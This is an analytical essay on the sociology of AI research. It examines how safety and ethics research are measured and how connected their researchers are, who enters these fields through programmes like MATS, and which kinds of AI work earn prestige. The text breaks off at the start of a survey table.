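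Most of these safety papers came from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. The study's search for links to known safety groups, training programmes and funders found them in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text could be retrieved. The search probably missed about a tenth of the affiliations. Even so, the result supports the academic who told McAleese that a count of safety organisations leaves out many university researchers. It can't be used to work out how many people are left out, because one paper may take a student a few months and another may take a team several years.

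Ethics has no comparable data series. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 1,278 papers on responsible AI at leading conferences in 2024, up from 992 in 2023. But the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) defines responsible AI to include safety, security and privacy as well as fairness, so the count does not separate ethics from safety.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind publish

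*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, January 2026) tried to measure safety's share of research at three frontier labs. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's publication index. A language model estimated from the titles alone how likely each item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted an item as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one, then fitted a curve over time for each company.

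Safety's share of published items fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. The 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly overlapped, so the differences between the companies are uncertain. Finke thought the worst flaw was treating every item alike, whether it was a post on a company's front page or an entry in an index of papers. Finke also suggested that Anthropic might be doing as much safety research as before while its capabilities staff had become more vocal about products such as Claude Code.

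Readers of the LessWrong version also pointed out that the count omitted Anthropic's separate alignment blog, so the fall at Anthropic may partly reflect where its researchers post. They added that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers its safety share.

A more serious objection was that labs rarely publish the research that improves their best models. Suppose a lab completes 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects, and publishes eight of the safety projects and nine of the capabilities projects. Safety would make up 47% of its publications but 10% of its projects. Finke's figures are therefore better evidence of what labs choose to publish than of how their researchers spend their time.

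### How Roytburg and Miller mapped safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller used publications to study collaboration, and concluded that a "schism" separates safety from ethics. They began with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences. Four cover machine learning or AI in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics or in secure and trustworthy systems. They left out preprints, and therefore much of the newest safety work.

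Roytburg and Miller wrote lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords to find papers. In a test on 225 papers that they had labelled by hand, the keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but also matched many unrelated ones. So they had a language model check the title and abstract of every paper that matched a keyword. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

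Each paper's score was its number of safety keywords divided by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. A paper that scores 1 is pure safety, one that scores 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. The two fields were almost equal in size, with 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones.

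Roytburg and Miller scored each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers combined. They built the network from the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had co-written a paper.

Of those 4,564 authors, 51% had mixed scores, 27% were pure safety and 22% were pure ethics. The mixed share suggests that the two communities are not sealed off from each other, but it may overstate their overlap. An author needs only one keyword from the other list to count as mixed, and the safety list includes words as general as "testing" and "validation". A researcher who works only on racial bias could count as mixed after mentioning validation once. An author whose two papers were drawn at random from the filtered set would also have a mixed score about 59% of the time. The actual share is somewhat lower, which suggests that authors specialise, though not very strictly.

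### Homophily and null models

Homophily is the tendency to collaborate with people in one's own group, and network researchers measure it as the share of ties that stay inside a group. In a hypothetical network of six authors, Ana, Ben and Cem work mainly on safety, and Dev, Eve and Fay work mainly on ethics. Every pair within each field has written a paper together, which gives six ties. Cem and Dev have also written a paper together, which adds a seventh. Six of the seven ties join people in the same field, so homophily is 6/7, or 86%.

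To judge whether 86% is high, one needs to know what chance would produce. A null model provides this comparison by keeping some features of the network and randomising others. In a label shuffle, the ties stay where they are and the six authors receive the three safety labels and three ethics labels at random. There are 20 ways to do this:

| Result of the shuffle | Number of ways | Homophily |
|---|---:|---:|
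| Each trio has a single label | 2 | 86% |
| Both trios are split, and Cem and Dev have the same label | 8 | 43% |
| Both trios are split, and Cem and Dev have different labels | 10 | 29% |

The average is 40%, far below the real figure. But a random shuffle matches the real figure 2 times in 20, so a network this small would be weak evidence of a preference. In a network of thousands of authors, a gap this large would almost never arise by chance.

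Another null model, degree-preserving rewiring, keeps each person's number of co-authors but changes who those co-authors are. Cem and Dev would still have three co-authors each, and everyone else would have two. Such controls can change a finding. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of co-authorship in computer science, used a permutation test that controlled for each author's number of co-authors. It did not find the homophily among men that some earlier studies had reported, possibly because those studies had not controlled for the structure of the network.

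### How separate the authors are

Roytburg and Miller found homophily of 83.1%, higher than in either of their null models. They took this to mean that more than four in five collaborations are between people who all work exclusively on safety or all work exclusively on ethics.

That reading conflicts with the study's definitions. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because its keywords would have made at least one of them a mixed author. If the calculation included only pure authors, homophily would be 100%.

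Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of the ties involving a safety author are with another safety author, and 68.2% of those involving an ethics author are with another ethics author. The published figures fit together if there are just two groups, so Roytburg and Miller probably assigned authors with keywords from both fields to whichever field had more. With two groups, the percentages work out to 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between them, so 83.1% of ties (491 of 591) stay inside a group. If authors mixed at random, groups of these proportions would keep about half of the ties inside.

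The way authors are labelled exaggerates their apparently strong preference for collaborating within their own field. Each paper gives all its co-authors the same keywords, so they tend to have similar scores even if they chose one another without regard to field. Shuffling labels among authors removes this similarity, so the real network would show more same-field collaboration than the null model even if authors had no such preference. A fairer test would shuffle labels among papers and then recalculate the authors' scores.

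The distances between authors suggest a milder separation. Two people who have written a paper together are one hop apart, and two who merely share a co-author are two hops apart. Roytburg and Miller calculated how many pairs of authors they could connect within a given number of hops:

| Pair of authors | Within 3 hops | Within 5 hops | Within 7 hops |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both safety | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
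| Both ethics | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One safety, one ethics | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

Within five hops, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, significantly fewer than the 21.5% expected from shuffled labels. Ethics authors are spread thinly across the network, and only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs are connected within the same distance. On this measure, ethics authors are closer to safety authors than to one another. By seven hops, safety–ethics pairs no longer differ significantly from the average for same-field pairs.

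### Whether a few people hold the fields together

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields is fragile because it depends on a small elite. The 1% of authors with the most collaborators, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. Roytburg and Miller then removed the best-connected authors and repeated the count.

| Authors removed | Share of paths through | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired ties |
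|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| 50 | Top 1% | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% |
| 100 | Top 1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0 | Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | Top 5% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | Top 5% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect almost everyone, whatever their field. When the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random, the top 1% still carry 52.9% of the paths. If the concentration came from a gap between the two fields, random labels should largely remove it.

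The collapse to zero after 100 removals also happens in both null models, probably because the 100 people removed include the whole of the top 1%, so it isn't evidence of fragility either. Roytburg and Miller write that connectivity falls far faster in the real network than in the null models, but their figures for the top 5% don't support this. After 200 removals, that group's share has fallen by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired ties.

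When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, homophily among the rest rose from 83.1% to 90.7%, which suggests that people with the most collaborators are more likely than others to work across safety and ethics. The study gives good reason to believe that researchers favour their own field, but "schism" is too strong a word for a network in which half the regular authors have used both vocabularies.

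### What safety and ethics papers discuss

People can work together without their papers addressing the same questions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the papers' content, and the current version of their study covers 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics set is every paper from AIES and FAccT since 2018. Safety has no such conference, so they took an existing collection of peer-reviewed safety papers and added work, including preprints, from 35 labs and individual researchers. As a result, safety papers were often included because of who wrote them. The sample leaves out fairness research at general machine-learning conferences, some of which may be closer to safety work in method.

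Safety and ethics papers both include work on opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and the malicious use of AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the most striking overlap in methods for learning what people value and getting systems to act on it. The two fields often approach the same subject differently. For instance, ethics papers on models that anyone can download concentrate on accountability, while safety papers on them mostly consider misuse.

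Other subjects belong almost entirely to one field. Only the ethics papers deal with facial recognition, racial disparities and the lack of any way for people to challenge an automated decision. They also describe involving affected people in the design of systems, a method almost absent from the safety papers. Hidden "backdoors" in models and systems that improve themselves appear only in the safety papers, which also contain most attempts to trace the circuits inside a neural network.

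Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then asked how the papers treat the other field. A language model read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. One was for engagement, meaning how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions. The other was for integration, meaning how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high, which produced four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
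|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh place 95.4% of all papers in the disengagement category, which they describe as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the two fields. But their scoring puts any paper that doesn't mention the other field in this category, including a technical paper on neural circuits whose author had no reason to discuss lending discrimination. The figure therefore may not show that the fields are ignoring each other. Comparing it with the figure for two fields that aren't in conflict, such as computer vision and robotics, would help to show whether 95.4% is unusually high.

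The remaining 163 papers are more informative, though few. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing, for example by arguing that attention to future catastrophes hides present harms. Safety papers were more likely to combine the two fields' concerns, often without discussing where the fields disagree. The model's scores are uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, and their scores at first matched the model's only moderately. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's explanations and revised some of their scores, so the higher agreement isn't an independent check.

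Safety and ethics researchers engage with each other most directly over human values. About 31% of the 59 bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. Some bridging papers use a safety technique, such as training a model on human preferences, to address the ethical question of whose preferences should count. None of them deals with robustness to attack, compared with 20% of the disengaged papers. Safety and ethics researchers seem to have found less to discuss with each other where the work is mostly engineering.

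### Universities, labs and people who move between them

Safety researchers also collaborate across institutions. Doctoral students in social science at Columbia University mapped these collaborations in *What holds AI safety together?*, using 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025 by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network, although academics and company researchers formed distinct clusters within it.

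Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were the three institutions that produced the most papers, but elite universities were more central, meaning they had more ties to other well-connected institutions. The students concluded that the labs were relatively insular. They also found that fewer than 10% of authors had listed several affiliations across their papers, but these authors made up over 60% of the top quarter when authors were ranked by how often they lay on the shortest paths between others. Most had changed sector in mid-career, such as academics who joined a company.

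Those movers may well carry ideas and contacts between universities and labs. But someone usually needs at least two papers in the set to show a change of affiliation, and people with more papers tend to have more co-authors and so lie on more paths. Comparing the movers with people who wrote as many papers but never moved would show how much the move itself matters.

Readers on LessWrong thought 200 papers was too few, especially since the students had chosen them partly from the forum's own reading lists. One pointed out that a single fellowship programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers. Fellows in such programmes may list the university where they are studying, which would make universities look more central than they are. The students agreed that this was possible and planned to check.

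Another reader wanted the same map for capabilities research. The students are considering making one as a comparison, but for now their network contains only safety papers, and Roytburg and Miller removed capabilities papers from theirs. So neither study can measure how often safety and capabilities researchers write papers together.

Other evidence indicates that the labs are less insular than the 200 papers suggest. In the count of papers at the three machine-learning conferences, DeepMind researchers helped write 107 safety papers, but the study credited DeepMind as the lead organisation on only 42. The study used a stricter rule for crediting companies as lead organisations than for other groups, which somewhat exaggerates the gap. Even so, the gap suggests that DeepMind's researchers often contribute to safety papers led by people elsewhere.

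## Who does the work and how they enter the field

Men are the majority in almost every sample of people who work on AI, though by a smaller margin in ethics than in machine learning generally. In 2018–2020, authors at the two main ethics conferences were more likely to be white and American than authors at leading computer science conferences. Safety has no such conference, so much of what outsiders know about its newcomers comes from the MATS fellowship programme, which places about 120 people per cohort with research mentors.

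### Gender

Nobody has used the same method to count women in capabilities, safety and ethics. Figures for AI as a whole have to stand in for figures on capabilities, which is reasonable because safety and ethics are small parts of AI research.

*Learning representations of learning representations* (2024) used first names to infer the gender of authors on 24,445 papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2024. The method worked for only 42% of first authors and 50% of last authors, and failed on many non-Western names. Stanford HAI published a count of people outside China with visible AI research or inventions. Axios's *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) reports LinkedIn's figures on new hires, which come from members' profiles. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers, 502 of whom answered a question about gender.

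Two studies compare ethics with other AI research. *Are AI ethics conferences different and more diverse* (Acuna and Liang, 2021) estimates authors' gender and race from their names, using 381 papers at FAccT and AIES and 14,179 papers at ten computer science conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (Tint, 2026) covers natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Tint searched for the 50 most relevant authors on each of 15 topics and looked up the pronouns in their biographies. For safety, *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* (MATS, 2026) gives the gender of MATS applicants.

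| People counted | Year | Women | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|
| AI researchers answering a survey | Published 2025 | 10% | *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* |
| First authors at ICLR | 2024 | 21% | *Learning representations of learning representations* |
| New hires in US AI jobs | 2025 | 26% | Axios |
| US AI authors and inventors | 2025 | 28% | Stanford HAI |
| Applicants to MATS | 2026 | 31% | MATS |
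| Authors at ten computer science conferences | 2018–2020 | 21% | Acuna and Liang |
| Authors at FAccT and AIES | 2018–2020 | 32% | Acuna and Liang |
| Leading NLP researchers, 12 other topics | Published 2026 | 18% | Tint |
| Leading NLP researchers on fairness, bias and ethics | Published 2026 | 34% | Tint |

Estimates of the share of women in AI as a whole range from 10% to 28% because they cover different groups of people. LinkedIn, for example, counts many AI jobs outside research. Surveys can also attract respondents who don't represent the field. Women made up 61% of participants in *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a pilot survey of the AI community, compared with about 22% of the field.

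The comparisons within a single study are more reliable, and both put women's share 11 to 16 percentage points higher in ethics. But ethics is so small that most women in AI research work in other areas. Stanford HAI reports 2025 attendance of 26,380 at NeurIPS, 8,000 at ICML and 630 at FAccT. Even if only a fifth of NeurIPS attendees were women, they would outnumber all FAccT attendees by about eight to one.

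The gender balance in safety work is harder to establish. In 2024 about 125 alignment researchers answered a survey advertised on online forums, and men outnumbered women by almost nine to one. Women made up a larger share, 26%, of the 2,078 people who answered the effective altruism movement's 2024 survey. Neither survey has a meaningful response rate, because nobody knows how many eligible people saw the invitation. MATS's records don't have that problem, but they cover people trying to enter the field, and the gender figures include only 1,373 of about 2,200 applicants in 2026.

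Those records show that most of the imbalance exists before anyone reads an application. Across four cohorts, 8.2% of male applicants and 7.8% of female applicants met the mentors' standard for admission. At the men's rate, about four more women would have met it, in addition to the 77 who did. Women were 24% of applicants three cohorts earlier, so the imbalance has also been shrinking.

Women hold a smaller share of senior positions. At ICLR in 2024 they were 21% of first authors but 18% of last authors, who are usually the senior researchers on a paper. In LinkedIn data reported in HR Brew's *Women hold just 1 in 4 AI roles, LinkedIn finds*, women were 13% of executives at AI companies across 27 countries. No comparable figures exist for senior staff in safety and ethics separately.

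### Ethnicity, country and discipline

Acuna and Liang estimated that 52% of authors at the ethics conferences were white, compared with 37% at the computer science conferences. Black authors made up 3.4% and 2.7% respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. In *Blooming in Muddy Waters*, a year-long study of people of colour at three AI ethics conferences, Tafesse similarly concluded that they had done much to set the field's research agenda but remained under-represented at its meetings.

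Country probably explains much of the difference in white authorship. American institutions accounted for 74% of authorships at the ethics conferences and 42% at the others. China had 19% of authorships in computer science, but only eight authorships at FAccT and AIES over three years. Comparing only authors in the United States would show whether ethics is whiter than computer science within one country. The geographical pattern is similar in Tint's more recent sample, where 10% of the fairness researchers and 27% of the others worked in Asia. However, the fairness group included every researcher in the sample based in Oceania and one of the two based in Africa.

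Safety research also leans towards the United States, as the Georgetown publication data showed. There is no good figure for the ethnicity of safety researchers. MATS asks applicants about race, but many answers are missing and most groups are small. In the 2024 effective altruism survey, 75% of respondents were white, but many respondents do not work on AI.

AI ethics conferences draw on other disciplines more than computer science conferences do, but about 70% of authors at FAccT and AIES still published mainly in computer science or AI, compared with 88% at the computer science conferences. Medicine, economics, psychology and sociology each accounted for about 1%. A quarter of the ethics authors had also published at the computer science conferences, while fewer than 1% of the computer science authors had published at FAccT or AIES. These figures stop in 2020 and leave out people who do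 ethics work without publishing at conferences, such as lawyers and campaigners.

### Routes into capabilities and ethics work

The standard route into capabilities research is a doctorate in machine learning, often with internships at a company, followed by a job as a research scientist. Software engineers can also enter by building the systems that train and run models. Of the American authors and inventors in the Stanford HAI figures, 42% had a doctorate, 34% a master's degree and 13% only a bachelor's degree. The figures exclude engineers who neither publish nor patent, and these engineers are probably less likely to have doctorates.

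People enter ethics by more routes. A sociologist may study how welfare officers use a risk score, a lawyer may challenge the score in court, and a human-computer interaction specialist may test whether claimants understand it. Staff at a civil rights organisation may learn about the same system through complaints from the people it affects. Other ethics researchers trained in machine learning and then specialised in fairness. These routes share no single programme or credential, which is one reason ethics has no equivalent of MATS's admissions data.

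Google, IBM and Microsoft were all among the ten institutions with the most authorships at FAccT and AIES. A researcher who depends on such a company for a grant or a job has a reason to choose a question it is willing to fund. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) raises concerns about the subjects that go unstudied as a result. It compares the situation with medicine, where people worry about conflicts of interest when companies pay for evaluations of their own products.

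### Fellowships and donors in AI safety

Someone entering safety often starts with online forums or a university reading group, then applies for a fellowship. Fellows spend a few months on a project with an experienced researcher. They leave with a paper or a draft, a reference and contacts at the non-profits and labs that might hire them. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* describes a cohort of 63 fellows, paid $30 an hour, with 20 mentors. By summer 2026 MATS had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

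By one estimate, safety fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, around twice McAleese's 2025 total for the whole field. Even if McAleese missed half the field, there could be as many graduates that year as existing jobs. However, some people complete more than one fellowship, and others return to university or their previous careers.

Donors pay for much of this system. One foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), probably provides more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on grants in the field. Coefficient Giving rules out some kinds of project, so a group proposing one of them may be unable to hire anyone, even if many people want to work there. Incubators and donors also look for founders with credibility, which people in safety usually gain through research. This makes it harder for experienced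 managers from other industries to start an organisation.

In a 2025 survey that MATS (2026) analysed, the benefit of the programme that former fellows mentioned most often was better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Credentials and contacts together received more than twice as many mentions as skills. The 123 respondents chose to take part, and former fellows who had left the field were probably less likely to answer.

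### How a required skill filters applicants

MATS's admissions process shows how a field can select for one kind of background without naming it. As MATS (2026) explains, a language model graded applications in summer 2026. For the empirical track, MATS combined the grades into a single score:

Score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine-learning engineering makes up 50% of the technical grade, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. The relevance score is 1 for experience directly related to the research on offer, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.6 for distant experience.

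Suppose two applicants both get 80 out of 100 for research skills and soft skills. One is a machine-learning student with directly relevant experience and 80 in every technical subject, for a total score of 80. The other is a sociologist who studies automated welfare decisions and gets 20 for machine-learning engineering, 20 for software engineering and 60 for mathematics. If the sociologist's experience counts as distant, the total is about 46. The relevance multiplier alone lowers the sociologist's score by 16 points, although both applicants are equally good researchers. MATS has separate tracks for policy and governance, where the sociologist might do better, but the empirical track would still have few people with that training.

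Coding skill may matter less than MATS's selectors assumed. In three cohorts, in a random pairing of an admitted and a rejected applicant, the admitted one had the higher score on a standard coding test 70% to 78% of the time. But among those admitted, coding scores barely correlated with mentors' later evaluations. In its analysis, MATS recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. The result doesn't prove that coding is unimportant, because applicants with low scores probably needed other strengths to get in, and mentors never evaluated the applicants MATS rejected.

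References from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than any other kind of reference. They may indicate relevant experience, but they also favour applicants who already know people in the field.

### Why many fellows cannot find jobs

AI safety employers mostly want experienced people. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 vacancies at eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, or about four jobs, were clearly open to people at the start of their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Eleven advertisements gave a minimum number of years' experience, and the median minimum was four years.

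The other 48% gave no clear sign of seniority, so some of those jobs may also suit beginners. Organisations may also hire former fellows without advertising, which would make entry easier than the vacancies suggest. But AIS Hiring Snapshot notes that senior jobs often go unadvertised too. The share of early-career jobs was similar at Anthropic, where most vacancies are unrelated to safety. AI companies in general may therefore prefer experienced candidates, although one lab is weak evidence for this.

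The shortage of senior researchers sustains itself. New researchers need supervision, so organisations with few supervisors prefer to hire people who can work alone. Fewer beginners then get the experience they need to supervise others. More fellowships can't fix this unless they also produce research managers or attract senior people from other fields.

Fellowships also select mainly for research ability, while safety organisations struggle to find people to run operations, manage programmes and lead teams. Policy jobs have other requirements, such as citizenship, a law degree or willingness to live in Washington or Brussels. No similar survey covers vacancies in ethics, so it is unclear whether newcomers to that field face the same shortage of junior posts.

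### Two explanations for who works on what

One explanation for the larger share of women in ethics is that people with different experiences notice different harms. A woman wrongly rejected by a hiring system, for example, may think to test it for bias when her male colleagues do not. Another explanation is that people choose the field that addresses concerns they already have. If the first explanation is right, a lab could find more kinds of harm by hiring people from a wider range of backgrounds. If the second is right, a lab that became more diverse but hired only people who shared its existing priorities could still overlook the same harms.

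Both explanations could be true, since a bad experience may have first made someone care about fairness. Neither covers people who end up in a field because another was closed to them. Tint finds some self-selection unsurprising but argues that barriers elsewhere in NLP widen the gap. Students look for role models like themselves, and supervisors may prefer students who resemble them. Researchers whose first language has few datasets may also find it almost impossible to work on mainstream problems in that language, and so move into research on linguistic diversity.

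The evidence is suggestive at best. Among 719 people who applied to two MATS programmes in 2024, men were more interested in interpretability and women in governance. Their interests differed before they entered the field, but this may reflect what they had studied more than which harms worried them.

*Studying People to Study AI* asked 93 safety and ethics researchers to rate four risks: programmers losing their skills, the decline of minority languages, biased decisions and human extinction. Comparisons between disciplines on each risk separately found only one statistically significant difference. Technical researchers were less likely than governance researchers to think that the decline of languages had already begun. This counts against the idea that people in different disciplines have sharply different fears. But most recruitment was through a conference meant to bring safety and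 ethics together, and groups of 10 to 32 people are too small to reveal moderate differences. Comparing disciplines also provides little evidence about differences by gender or ethnicity.

In a better study, researchers would survey students before they specialise, asking which harms worry them, and then follow them for several years. If students' early concerns predicted their field and changed little afterwards, the better explanation for differences between fields would be that people choose fields that match their concerns. If students with similar concerns entered different fields and their concerns later diverged, training and colleagues would matter more. MATS could run a smaller version by surveying applicants who only just got in and those who only just missed out, because the two groups should be similar at the start.

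A test of whether experience affects what people notice has to compare people within one field. Researchers with the same training and seniority but different backgrounds could examine the same hiring system and list its possible harms. If women or members of ethnic minorities identified real problems that their colleagues missed, that would be evidence that experience affects what people notice, and choice of field could not easily explain the result. Any long-term study would also need to follow people who leave, including those whose employers push them out, such as Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the ethics researchers whom Google dismissed.

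## Which work earns prestige among researchers

Machine-learning researchers take AI safety more seriously than they did in 2016, and their leading conferences now publish and reward it. It is harder to tell whether they admire it as much as capabilities work, because the main surveys cover what worries researchers or what they think society should prioritise, not whose work they respect. Ethics research seems to have gained less, although researchers name bias as their chief worry roughly as often as extinction.

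Status is the esteem of peers. It differs from pay, from authority, and from fame, which depends on people outside the field. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has both status and fame. An engineer who rescues failing training runs may have high status among colleagues but be unknown to everyone else.

### Abbott on purity and Merton on reputation

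The sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in 1981 that members of a profession rank work by its purity. In pure work, professionals apply their own field's knowledge and exclude matters such as a client's emotions, debts or politics. In medicine, a specialist who advises other doctors would rank above a family doctor whose patients bring up their money troubles. Abbott thought the public often ranks professionals differently, because outsiders admire people who deal directly with disorder.

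A rival theory in *Work and honor in the law*, a study of lawyers' prestige, is that lawyers think highly of work for powerful clients. The two theories can be hard to separate, since a lawyer who handles tax for a large bank does abstract work for a powerful client. *Professional Impurities* adds that some impure work raises a professional's status. Advising a government, for example, involves politics but may bring prestige.

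Robert Merton, another sociologist, was more concerned with who does the work. His paper *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that eminent scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. This happens mainly when a famous scientist and an unknown one write a paper together or make the same discovery independently. Merton named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more.

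Recognition can also bring better facilities, which help a scientist produce more work worth recognising. Merton therefore distinguished the status system of science, based on honour, from its class system, based on unequal opportunities to do research. Readers also use famous names to choose what to read. Each chemist read only about half of 1% of the articles in chemistry journals, so a paper by an unknown author could easily go unnoticed. This bias towards famous names is unfair to junior scientists, but it can help a good idea spread if a famous colleague's name is on the paper.

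Merton found the laureates credible because they were describing a system that benefited them. But interviews can't show how much extra credit a famous name brings, or how often the famous scientist's work was better.

### What the theories predict for AI

Neither theory was about AI, so the predictions below are inferences.

| Work | If researchers rank work by purity | If recognition follows reputation |
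|---|---|---|
| Model training | High for new learning algorithms, lower for cleaning data or tailoring a model to customers | High, because many of the best-known researchers and labs made their names in it |
| Alignment theory | Very high, because it is abstract and involves no users | Low while its authors are outsiders, higher once eminent researchers take it up |
| Interpretability | High, because the object of study is the network itself | High when famous researchers or labs publish it |
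| Red-teaming | Higher for mathematical attacks than for imitating abusive users | Low for most individuals, whose names are lost in long lists |
| Content moderation | Low, because it involves law, culture and abuse | Low, because it produces few signed papers |
| Ethics review | Low, because it involves contested values and the people affected | Low, because confidential advice earns no public credit |

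The theories differ most on alignment theory. Early alignment theory was about as abstract as AI research gets, yet it had little standing in machine learning. This counts against the purity theory, though Abbott's defenders could reply that purity means using the profession's own knowledge, and early alignment theory drew more on philosophy and decision theory. The theories also differ on how rankings change. A subject can become purer only if the work itself changes, but a few eminent converts could quickly improve its reputation.

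The survey of 93 safety and ethics researchers in *Studying People to Study AI* gives the purity theory mixed support. Technical researchers did less research with human participants than sociotechnical researchers, and were less interested in doing it, but their training could explain this just as well as a ranking of the work could. Respondents overall were more interested in field studies than laboratory studies, the opposite of what the purity theory would suggest.

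### Conferences, citations and credit

Safety and ethics researchers often seek recognition from different reviewers. Of the papers that Silva and Oduro collected, 76.5% came from machine-learning conferences, 21.1% from language-processing conferences and 2.5% from three ethics conferences. A safety researcher who publishes at a machine-learning conference has passed the same kind of peer review as a capabilities researcher. Reviewers at an ethics conference such as FAccT know an ethics researcher's subject better, but a machine-learning hiring committee may give the paper less weight.

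Safety accounts for a growing share of papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences, which shows that it has become a normal subject to publish on. The growth does not show that reviewers favor safety work more than before, because if safety submissions rose just as fast, the acceptance rate would be unchanged.

Safety papers have also won top awards. In 2024 ICML gave one to a study in which debates between language models helped less informed judges find the right answer. In 2025 ICLR gave one to a paper arguing that safety training often affects little more than the first few words of a model's response. Ethics papers have won awards too, including one at ICML in 2024 on how researchers define and measure diversity in datasets.

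Awards are too few to support a ranking. If a conference gives ten awards a year, and safety papers are 5% of its papers and as good as the rest, safety papers would win none in about 60% of years. Merton made a related point that when the number of honours is fixed, some equally good work has to miss out. His example was the French Academy, which had only 40 seats and never admitted Descartes or Molière.

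Safety articles in the Georgetown data are cited more on average, but this is weak evidence that researchers outside safety respect them, because many of the citations may come from other safety researchers. Counting only citations from capabilities papers would better show what capabilities researchers find useful, though people also cite work they dislike.

Reputation may matter within safety as well. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked researchers to assess 105 areas of work on AI reliability and security, warns that funders and newcomers may favour the most visible labs and neglect less publicised but more useful research. Merton's theory would predict this pattern.

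Universities have appointed researchers in both safety and ethics. MIT hired Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who works on alignment, and Berkeley hired Rediet Abebe, who studies algorithms and inequality. Both trained as computer scientists, so their appointments are weak evidence about the prospects of a sociologist who studies the same problems. Comparing hiring across fields fairly also requires knowing how many candidates each field had. Ten appointments from 50 safety candidates would be a better success rate than 60 from 600 capabilities candidates.

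Credit on model releases is harder to assign to individuals. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI listed staff under headings that included pretraining, alignment and evaluation, and thanked outside red-teamers in the acknowledgements. Alignment staff therefore received the same kind of credit as the people who trained the model, while outside testers received less. But researchers cite the report under the company's name. One of Merton's laureates similarly described remembering whose laboratory a paper came from but not its long list of authors.

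### What researchers want prioritised

The best-known survey on this subject, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, is now three years old. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They defined safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising risks rather than improving capabilities, and asked, "How much should society prioritize AI safety research ..."

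Of the 1,329 people who received that question, 70% wanted more priority for safety. But someone who thinks safety should get 5% of research funding, and believes it gets 2%, would also answer "more". Asked about the problem of an advanced system that does what people ask for but not what they want, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems. In another group of 671, 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

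*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a larger survey of 4,260 researchers, carried out in June and July 2024. Of these, 3,718 answered an open question about their greatest worry. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by other misuse and misinformation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a much smaller survey about catastrophic risk. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which comes closest to asking people to choose between caution and capabilities.

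| Survey | Answers | Question | Result |
|---|---:|---|---|
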